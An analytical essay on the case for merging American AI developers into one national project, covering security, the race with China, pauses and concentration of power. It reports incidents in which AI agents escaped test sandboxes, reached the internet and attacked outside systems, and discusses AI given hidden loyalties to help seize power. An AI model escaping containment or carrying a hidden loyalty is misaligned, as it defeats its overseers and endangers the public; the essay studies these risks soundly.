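A project meant to keep superintelligence from China would need SL5 security. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security agencies. Some companies may have a long way to go. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, says researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, which wouldn't meet even SL2.

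The experts disagreed most about the top security levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a determined great power. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. Stricter security would also slow research, so too much of it could shorten a project's lead.

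*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of detailed rules for SL5, the top security level. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 highly skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. It aims to let companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding they need it.

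Vetting is the clearest example of a task that companies may not be able to do themselves. Under the draft, employees would fill in a private version of the government's security clearance form, and the company would check it against whatever records it can lawfully see. Only the government can search its own intelligence files for a job applicant's name. Thiergart and colleagues call company vetting inherently limited and suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers.

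These security measures don't require the companies to merge. The government already grants security clearances to employees of competing defence contractors, and it could warn five AI companies about the same spy. However, separate companies would need more guards, inspectors and secure buildings than one project of the same total size, and trained investigators might be scarce.

Government security also fails. RAND lists American intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security. The Manhattan Project had military guards and strict secrecy, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed bomb designs from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union.

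A single project would have fewer separate security systems to attack, but it could have more people and buildings to protect if it grew larger than the companies it replaced. One disloyal employee might also learn more, because the best ideas of every company would be in one place. Managers could limit this by telling each team only what it needs to know, but that would lose some of the benefit of combining the companies' secrets.

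Davidson and Hadshar think one project would probably protect model weights better against terrorists and minor states than against China. Stronger defences would keep out weaker attackers, but China has the skill to keep trying and would have a stronger motive. So a merger could do more to stop dangerous AI from spreading than to preserve the lead.

Strict security would also make it harder to pool the chips. The draft standard requires each system that handles the weights directly to sit within one facility, and large transfers between facilities to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues say this may make it infeasible to train a model across several sites. The companies' chips are in many data centres around the country. Anthropic's large site in Indiana had the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s at the end of 2025, less than a tenth of the five developers' total.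 Until the project built a much bigger site, its largest secure training run might be no larger than one company could manage alone. It could still use the other sites for experiments that didn't need the weights.

The ideas behind the weights are much harder to contain because, according to a later RAND report, they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

### Adding it up

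The calculation below uses the 10 months from four equal companies, with invented figures for the two main losses.

| Effect | Change in the lead | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling computing power | +10 months | Epoch AI's growth rate, and an assumption that the companies are equal |
| Merging the companies | −6 months | A guess |
| Chinese acceleration | −6 months | A guess |
| Total | −2 months | |

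Only the first line uses measurements, and converting computing power into a lead in ability still requires an assumption. Davidson and Hadshar discuss the two losses but don't quantify them. Neither the United States nor China has merged its frontier developers, so there is no direct experience to measure. With losses of three months from the merger and two from China's acceleration, the lead would grow by five months.

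The timing of the gains and losses matters as well as their total. The companies would lose time during the merger, while much of the benefit from pooling their resources would come years later. If the present lead is between four months and a year, a six-month delay could use up most of it, or even put China ahead for a while.

Better security could justify a merger even if merging shortened the lead. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead, and a theft would wipe out the lead. If separate companies face a 50 percent chance of theft, their expected lead is four months. A merged project with a six-month lead and a 30 percent chance of theft would have an expected lead of 4.2 months. But if the government helped the separate companies cut their risk to 40 percent, their expected lead would be 4.8 months.

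## Would a project founded to win a race slow down for safety?

Even a long lead makes AI safer only if the people who hold it are willing to give some of it up. If the United States is eight months ahead and stops for three months to fix a fault while China carries on, it will be five months ahead when it starts again. The safety argument for a single project depends on the project's leaders accepting that loss. But under the race argument, they would have a reason to refuse, because Congress would have funded the project in order to stay ahead.

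The two arguments don't strictly contradict each other, since leaders could aim to come first and still use any spare months for safety. But they would have to decide how many months they could spare, and that gets harder as AI gets more powerful. In the earlier example of an intelligence explosion, the leader was eight times ahead in efficiency at month 19 and 32 times ahead at month 22. If it paused for those three months, it would be only four times ahead at month 22. A six-month pause would let its rival catch up. A pause would therefore shrink the lead most during an intelligence explosion, which is when Aschenbrenner thinks the United States would most need to pause.

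### Why a lead might be necessary

The best reply is Aschenbrenner's point that nobody can risk slowing down without a secure lead. Similarly, in the formal race model, the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead. A supporter can also say that critics of racing want time for safety research but have no plan for getting it.

This is partly right, but a lead is only one of the things the project would need to slow down. Its leaders would also have to know roughly how big the lead was, expect it to survive a pause, and have the authority to stop and a reason to do it.

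A project that is ahead but worried about losing will give up only the part of its lead that it is sure of. Suppose officials believe the lead is between four months and a year, and insist on staying at least three months ahead. They can pause for nine months if they plan on the high figure, but for only one month if they plan on the low one. Officials who think that losing would be intolerable will probably plan on the low figure, and if they suspect that China is hiding its best work, they may conclude that they can't pause at all.

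The effect of a pause on the project's lead depends on what China does in the meantime. Chinese theft from the project could shrink the lead by far more than the length of the pause. The project would keep its whole lead if China paused for just as long, which is more likely if China can see that the Americans have stopped. That is difficult to see when the work takes place in a secure facility.

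### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project began because scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on The Nuclear Secrecy Blog that this fear peaked among American scientists in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that the Germans might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. He had seen no intelligence about the German programme. He correctly assumed that German physicists knew what the Americans knew, but wrongly concluded that they must be building a bomb.

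That same month Germany decided against a crash programme. Its armaments minister, Albert Speer, and its physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). They also needed the workers and raw materials for other weapons.

The Americans took a long time to accept that the German work was going nowhere. British intelligence had concluded this by the end of 1943. In January 1944 General Groves replied that he could not treat the conclusion as final while any definite possibility remained that it was wrong. In February the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told a few congressmen that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". By June he was describing the race in the past tense. The Alsos mission followed the Allied armies to seize German papers, laboratories and scientists. In late November its chief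 scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, found that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. Groves does not seem to have been fully convinced until the spring of 1945.

The project continued and supplied the two bombs that the United States dropped on Japan in August 1945. Wellerstein writes that only one scientist at Los Alamos, Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, left once Germany was out of the race. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that his doubts started in March 1944, when Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

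Rotblat later asked colleagues why they had stayed. Most often they said they wanted to find out whether the theory worked. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral qualms and were happy to let other people decide how to use their work.

When Rotblat asked to leave, the head of intelligence at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing him of spying for the Soviets. Rotblat easily showed that much of it was invented. The intelligence chief admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. His colleagues heard that he was worried about his wife in Poland. So the one scientist who acted on the news about Germany could not use it to persuade anyone else.

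This case shows that a project founded to beat a rival can continue for another purpose after the rival drops out, but not that it will ignore a safety problem. Rotblat objected to the bomb's purpose, not to the danger of building it, and the United States still had a war to win against Japan. The delay is probably more relevant to AI. Groves accepted the British finding more than a year after it was made. If American officials took that long to believe good news about China, a lead of four months to a year would be gone before they felt safe enough to use it.

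### The missile gap

In the late 1950s the United States was ahead in long-range missiles, but many of its politicians and officials believed it was behind. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) gives the official estimates.

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missile force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles by some time between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 |
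| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in service |

Even the last estimate was too high. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were mass-producing missiles. American analysts knew a lot about Soviet missile tests but very little about how many missiles the Soviets were deploying. They would have preferred not to give numbers, but they thought the threat was too important to leave out. Since they couldn't see most of the country, they reasoned, much as Groves had about Germany, that a lack of evidence for deployed missiles did not mean there were none.

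Money and politics also affected the estimates. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* reports that the Air Force, whose budget would benefit from a large Soviet threat, expected about 200 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. People leaked intelligence to politicians who wanted to discredit President Eisenhower. At the height of the controversy, Eisenhower suspended spy flights over the Soviet Union for 16 months because he was worried about Soviet protests and hoped for an arms control deal.

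Satellites eventually showed which side was ahead. The first fully successful one, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. But according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, the government had no definitive proof until late 1961. Bird and Bird think the gap had favoured the United States since 1961 at the latest, and probably since 1959. So for perhaps two years, the country had a lead it could not have used, because its leaders didn't know about it.

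Intelligence agencies can also underestimate a rival. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, earlier than most American analysts had expected. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the German bomb and the missile gap as warnings about AI. They are good warnings, but both cases are famous because the fear turned out to be mistaken, so they can't tell us how often such fears are wrong.

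American officials know more about Chinese AI than they knew about Soviet missiles, because Chinese companies publish many of their models and anyone can test them. If an American project frightened China into moving its best work into a secret facility, the project's leaders would lose some of the information they needed to judge when they could safely pause. Experts at RAND, cited in Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025), point out that countries struggled to track even their rivals' progress on nuclear weapons, and expect AI software to be harder to track.

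### Apollo 1 and Hanford

On 27 January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal for Apollo 1. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen, in which ordinary materials burn fiercely, and the hatch opened inwards, so the pressure inside held it shut. The agency hadn't classed the test as hazardous, because the rocket carried no fuel. Its review board found many faults in design and workmanship, and concluded that the Apollo team had focused so much on the hard problems of space travel that it neglected more ordinary questions of crew safety.

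The rush to meet Kennedy's deadline of landing on the Moon by the end of the decade probably contributed to the Apollo 1 fire. But NASA had also used pure oxygen in its earlier spacecraft without a fatal fire, and that success may have made engineers complacent.

After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA flew no astronauts for more than 20 months while engineers redesigned the hatch, removed flammable materials and changed the air in the cabin at launch. It still landed astronauts on the Moon in July 1969. This is the best historical evidence that a government project can stop in the middle of a race, and supporters of a national AI project could emphasise it more than they do. But conditions were unusually favourable for a pause. The whole country knew about the astronauts' deaths, Congress held hearings, and the engineers could work out what had gone wrong. The Soviet Union also lost a cosmonaut, Vladimir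 Komarov, in April 1967 and stopped its own crewed flights for about 18 months, so NASA's pause set it back much less in the race than it might have.

At Hanford, in Washington State, the government made plutonium for the Manhattan Project and then for the Cold War. Workers dissolved used reactor fuel to extract the plutonium, which released radioactive iodine into the air. The most important form of this iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so letting the fuel cool for another 24 days would cut the release to an eighth. But in the early years, the demand for plutonium was so urgent that workers often dissolved the fuel before it had cooled long enough.

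In December 1949 Hanford processed fuel that had cooled for about 16 days, instead of the usual three months or so, so that the military could practise detecting Soviet plutonium factories from their emissions. People living downwind did not find out until the Department of Energy released the records in 1986. Hanford also stored liquid waste in 177 underground tanks, dozens of which have leaked.

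Secrecy made this much easier, since neighbours can't object to a release they don't know about. Hanford doesn't show that private companies would have behaved better, because private contractors ran the site for the government and plenty of ordinary factories polluted too. The harm from Hanford fell mainly on people outside the project's leadership, whereas a loss of control over AI would threaten the leaders themselves. That gives them a stronger reason to be careful, provided they believe the danger is real.

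These comparisons may be too comforting. Rebecca Gibbons, who studies nuclear weapons policy, warns in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, September 2026) that the nuclear analogy fails in important ways. Governments try to keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under their control, which the Pentagon calls "surety". She thinks surety is much harder to achieve for advanced AI. Unlike plutonium, AI agents can look for weaknesses in their containment. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, working on a test task in a sealed environment, set up an unauthorised message board, found a way onto the internet and attacked the company Hugging Face to get the information they needed.

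Tooze (2026) argues in *Against historic normalization* that the nuclear arms race analogy reassures the people who invoke it, even when they mean it as a warning, because they know the race ended without a nuclear war. Similarly, Apollo's leaders had a second chance after the fire, which the leaders of a superintelligence project might not get.

### Anthropic's changed pledge

The strongest recent evidence for the best reply comes from Anthropic. Its earlier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company would pause development if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment for cases where Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

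One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still had an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

The old pledge had been weaker than many people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change, notes that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The change still supports the claim that a close rival makes restraint harder, because Anthropic had made the pledge voluntarily and gave competition as a reason for dropping it.

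This didn't require fear of China, because American competitors were close enough. A merger would remove those competitors, which might make a pledge easier to keep. But the head of a national project could reason as the executive did, with China in place of OpenAI, and decide that a four-month lead was not significant.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

Six months later, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work anyway. Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

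| Company | What it paused | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | The same attack and new security rules |
| OpenAI | Many other tasks involving its Astra models | Until each met a stricter security standard | Possible critical cyber capability |
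| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models | No end date given by 31 August | Three break-ins by Claude models |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | The same break-ins |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards | An agent that got round internet restrictions on 20 September |
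| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Poor results in internal safety tests |

OpenAI's two-week training pause became public on 18 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date the company restarted the large run. OpenAI also said in August that it was moving safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first.

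Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude models in a cyber evaluation reached the internet because an outside company had set up the test environment wrongly, and then gained access to real computer systems. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by the end of August, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* reports that Anthropic had moved many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to security and related work since April.

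OpenAI paused training of its top models in September after an agent in training bypassed its internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within the limits its testers set. By November OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the pause and the shelving delayed its work by only weeks.

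The companies were under a lot of outside pressure. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Britain's AISI reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5, which testers had deliberately connected to the internet, took unauthorised actions there. Gibbons mentions AI employees who asked for regulation and resigned publicly to draw attention to the risks. Voters were pressing members of Congress to slow AI down, and the incidents strengthened their case, according to *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story in Khaleej Times. We can't tell how cautious the companies would have been without this pressure.

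These events refute the literal claim that nobody can slow down without a secure lead, since two close competitors did. But they stopped only some of their work, mostly for weeks, and only after something had visibly gone wrong. A supporter of a merger can fairly say that making superintelligence safe might take a year, and that no company has shown it would stop for that long. The companies seem to agree that they couldn't do it alone. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic repeated its call for the whole industry to control its pace.

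A law could do that for American developers as well as a merger could, though neither would bind China. In the earlier example, a project that planned around the low estimate of its lead could pause for at most one month, which is not much longer than the companies paused while they were competing.

Small accidents also gave the companies a reason to stop that a project might not have. Anthropic admits that its tests before release had not shown how badly its models could misbehave. It learned this from accidents, and small accidents are useful because they persuade people that a danger is real. If the first serious accident with superintelligence were too severe to recover from, the project's leaders would have to stop on the basis of tests and arguments alone.

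### Would a secret project have stopped?

A single secret project would face less of this pressure. It would have no domestic rivals whose results outsiders could compare with its own. A foreign body such as AISI might not get to test its models. Employees could resign, but if they had signed secrecy agreements, they could not explain why, just as Rotblat could not. Some members of Congress would know about the project, but they might have to rely on what its leaders told them, as the congressmen Stimson briefed did.

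Secrecy might have prevented some of the accidents as well as hiding them. Keeping a project's computers off the internet would have made it much harder for an agent to reach Hugging Face. But if an agent tried to escape and failed, only people inside the project would know, and its leaders could treat the failed attempt as proof that their security worked.

If an agent escaped and attacked someone, the victim would probably notice the attack but not learn who was responsible. The government could then admit responsibility, which would reveal the project, or let people blame a foreign state. A project founded to beat China would have a strong incentive to keep quiet.

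Officials can still be more cautious than companies, as they were when they restricted access to Claude Fable 5. A government project also wouldn't lose customers during a pause. But officials objected when a company's caution conflicted with their plans. After Anthropic lost its contract in the dispute with the Pentagon, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Gibbons notes that the courts found this unlawful.

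Military programmes have a tradition of careful risk analysis, which a national project could inherit. American nuclear researchers devised the first formal methods for it at the height of the Cold War, according to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). But the paper also warns of a race to the bottom in how much risk the government accepts when it uses AI for national security. It recommends that military AI meet the same established limits on risk as other defence systems. A rushed project might instead set its limits after seeing how much risk its system poses.

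### What officials want, and when they would stop

American officials mostly describe the national effort as a contest to win. In a social media post quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, the Department of Energy called AI "the next Manhattan Project" and promised an American victory. The Harrises would have the same department supervise a project.

Jay Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force, comes closest to making the safety argument. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026. He added that coming second would increase the risks, particularly those from adversaries, and that "being first will better enable us to address those risks". This is the first half of Aschenbrenner's reasoning, but Clayton leaves out the second half, in which the leader uses its advantage to slow down. A few days earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's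 *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he had rejected a pause in developing more advanced models, arguing that backing away while other countries went ahead would be a poor strategy for the United States.

Clayton compared AI to aviation, saying the government had promoted both that industry and its safety. The comparison is fair for ordinary products, but regulators can ground a type of aircraft after a crash, and Clayton did not say what would lead him to ground an AI model. In an interview later that month, reported in Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, he said that the United States must "lead and lead responsibly" and named Russia, Iran and North Korea as competitors alongside China. With four rivals, officials could nearly always find a reason to think the lead was not yet secure.

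The proposals for a national project are not much clearer about when to stop. The two measures the USCC named in 2024 were about contracts and supplies. Aschenbrenner wants a lead that would allow a pause, but he leaves the decision to the people in charge. The Harrises' plan goes furthest because it provides for a halt. But people could still disagree about when a system had become too hard to control, and they would know that China was catching up.

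A stopping rule should specify which test results trigger a halt, who runs the tests and what has to change before work resumes. Anthropic's old policy specified some of this, and Amodei's proposed pause of 60 to 90 days after each new model is more precise. Suppose a national project started with an eight-month lead, trained two new generations of models and paused for 90 days after each. If all progress stopped during the pauses and China didn't pause, the project would lose about six months of its lead. With 60-day pauses, it would lose about four. The loss would be smaller if researchers could do other useful work during the pauses.

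The rule would need to bind the project before its leaders knew how close the race would be, because afterwards they would have a strong reason to make an exception. Someone outside the project would also need to enforce it. Anthropic could rewrite its own pledge when circumstances changed, and a project that answered only to the president could do the same without telling anyone.

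## What would one project do to political power at home?

Even if a national project kept the United States ahead of China and paused development whenever it should, it could still give a few Americans far too much power over the rest. Davidson and Hadshar consider this risk the main reason not to merge the AI developers. Supporters of a merger have to show that the risk is small or that somebody could contain it.

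### How a merger would concentrate power

After a merger, no other American organisation would have comparable AI, so no domestic rival could resist the project and no competitor's experts could expose its abuses. Without competition, the project would also lose a reason to prove that its systems serve society and not just their makers.

A single project would probably give the public less access to advanced AI. Companies that compete for customers sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices, while a single project could keep its best systems to itself. Davidson and Hadshar expect future AI to let people change their own lives on an unprecedented scale, so people without it would lose power relative to the project's leaders even if nobody took anything from them.

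The project would also be closer to the White House than any company is now, because a president could work closely with the head of one project but not with the heads of five companies. The project could draw on the government's money, intelligence and legal powers. The government would also have fewer independent experts to tell it when the project was wrong.

A merger would add less to all this if a single company were going to pull far ahead of the others anyway.

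### Seizing power with AI

In "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar point out that rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Hardliners who tried to take over the Soviet government in August 1991 failed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. A ruler whose AI systems could fight, police and administer would need far fewer people to cooperate.

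They describe two further dangers. Somebody involved in training an AI system could give it a hidden loyalty to one person, so that it passed every test and worked normally until that person needed its help. If it helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. A small group could also keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan, hack or persuade in ways nobody else could match.

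Merging AI developers into one project would affect some of these dangers more than others. Keeping several developers wouldn't stop AI from replacing people, since a government could still buy robot soldiers from a private company. But a plotter who relied on several suppliers would have to corrupt more than one of them. A single project could also more easily hide a loyalty in its AI, because fewer outsiders could detect it, and hoard its best systems, because it would face no competitive pressure to sell them.

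On the other hand, having several developers means having several leaders who might try to seize power. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the head of any project has a 5 percent chance of trying, and an attempt by the head of a single national project would succeed half the time. A single project then carries a 2.5 percent chance of a successful coup. With four companies, the chance that at least one leader tries is about 19 percent, so the country is safer only if rivals reduce each attempt's chance of success from one in two to less than about one in eight. Rivals with comparable systems could plausibly make that much difference, but they probably couldn't if one company had pulled far ahead during an intelligence explosion.

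Some critics of centralisation object to a single project even if its leaders never abuse their power, because everyone else would live at their mercy. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of this kind of domination. On his view, a slave with a kind master still isn't free, because the master could turn cruel. The critics also expect that the project would attract people who want power, and that having so much of it would corrupt its leaders. They would not depend on other people, so they would not have to care what others think.

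An American president might be able to use AI to read citizens' messages and replace uncooperative officials. Nuclear weapons don't give a president either of these powers, even though the US has enough of them to destroy any country.

### The case for putting the government in charge

Private companies also concentrate power, which is part of Aschenbrenner's case for a government project. Voters can remove a president but not the head of OpenAI. The Constitution's protections for speech and against unreasonable searches restrain the government but mostly not companies. Congress can summon officials and cut their budgets. A handful of companies might also collude, in which case having several would offer no protection.

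If somebody is going to hold this much power, it seems better to choose somebody the public can remove. This is a strong argument for an ordinary public agency but a much weaker one for a secret emergency project, because voters and legislators can't object to what they don't know about.

Harry Truman's experience shows how little a powerful legislator may learn about a secret government project. As a senator during the Second World War, he led a committee that investigated waste in military spending. When the committee inquired about the Hanford plutonium site in 1943, Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to leave it alone, and Truman agreed. He got a full briefing on the atomic bomb only in April 1945, after he had become president.

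Elections also come at fixed times, and on Aschenbrenner's timetable an intelligence explosion could start and finish between two presidential elections. Courts can act between elections, but only if somebody brings a case and the judges are willing to question officials about national security. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested both conditions in 2026.

### What happened when Anthropic refused

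American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to drop its limits on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not foreseen. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

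Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 pm on the 27th to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with it or any other agency. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin later noted that the two threats were contradictory, since they treated the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

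Anthropic refused. Just over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military business, and labelled the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged one label before Lin in San Francisco and the other before the federal appeals court in Washington.

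| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | San Francisco | Blocked the first label and Trump's ban for the time being |
| 8 April | Washington | Refused to suspend the second label |
| 27 August | San Francisco | Struck down the first label and blocked the wider bans |
| 25 September | Washington | Upheld the second label, by two votes to one |

So Gibbons's statement that the courts found the label unlawful is true of only one of the two.

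Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising the government, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law behind the first label concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic was not one. Officials had initially argued that the company could interfere with Claude after the military installed it. They later conceded that it had no such access, and that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

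The second law is broader, covering the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority in Washington held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to do certain tasks, whatever its motive. The judges also disagreed with Lin about retaliation, concluding that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not the company's public statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now punish any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked.

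The appeals court's majority worried about AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but not a reason why a contractor shouldn't use Claude for work unrelated to defence.

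Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

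The courts restrained the government, but slowly and only in part. In April, the judges refused to suspend the second label. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during an active conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. They agreed to hurry, but by the dates in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they took 200 days to decide the case, longer than the 180 days the Pentagon had allowed for removing Anthropic's products from its systems. Judges would probably defer at least as much to officials who said that a delay would let China reach superintelligence first.

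### If the state had owned the only developer

In a state-owned project, the person refusing would have been a director whom the president could probably fire. The ban on surveillance would have been an internal rule instead of a contract term, and a new director could have cancelled it without telling anyone. The same people would have decided which orders to give the AI and which orders to train it to refuse.

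There would also have been no company to bring a lawsuit. Anthropic could claim that officials had violated its right to free speech, but a government agency has no such right against the president. Its employees have some free speech rights, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the First Amendment doesn't protect what they say as part of their official duties. People who suspected the project of spying on them could sue, but they would have to show that the spying affected them. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it couldn't show that the government had intercepted their calls or certainly would.

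Anthropic could also afford to refuse. It says the label cost it billions of dollars in business, but it had other customers, and its valuation reportedly rose above $900 billion after the ban. A project funded entirely by the government would have found it much harder to refuse.

But Anthropic's refusal had less effect because the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI. Hegseth had already told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors". If four companies each have a 70 percent chance of refusing some use of AI, and decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is only 24 percent. A single private developer with the same 70 percent chance of refusing could, in theory, be a better check on the government.

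The government would be unlikely to leave a sole supplier alone. When Lin blocked the first label in March, she wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. The Pentagon had that option only because other companies sold something similar. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, its refusal would have left the military without frontier AI, and Hegseth would have had a much stronger reason to use the Defense Production Act.

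Having several developers therefore makes it more likely that officials will have to argue in public for a particular use of AI and that a judge will hear the objections, though it can't guarantee that the government will never use AI that way. The September ruling weakens even this protection. According to the National Law Review's analysis, the government could now label a software supplier a risk simply because it can update its product or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. With that power, the government could put a lot of pressure on private developers without merging them.

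### Could a better design limit the danger?

A supporter of a merger can answer that the project needs strong rules from the start. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes the most detailed set in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She interviewed experts on AI safety and governance, and takes no position on whether the government should centralise. She wants Congress to create a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority over the project. Researchers would need the board's approval before starting a model's main training run, refining the model, using it inside the project or giving it access to new systems. Each approval would require more than a simple majority, and the researchers would first have to present structured evidence that the risk was acceptable.

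Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, even a junior employee who saw signs of imminent danger could halt a training run. The employee might have to justify the decision within an hour, and increasingly senior people would have to approve a longer pause. Staff who disagreed with a decision could take it to a three-person panel, anonymously if a representative spoke for them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power plants, already has a similar process. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants whistleblower laws to protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely, because the current requirement of a "substantial and specific danger" may be hard to meet for AI.

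These rules would do a lot to prevent accidents, because they let the people closest to a model stop it. They would do less against a president who wanted to misuse a model that worked perfectly. Her plan lets the president order a halt, but it would be harder to stop a president who wanted to continue after the board had said no. Congress could protect the board's members from dismissal, though the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to do so since 2020.

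A president might be able to create the project without the legislation that was supposed to restrain it, in which case there might be no board. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a president could perhaps use the Defense Production Act to direct so much computing power to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether this would work without Congress or the courts.

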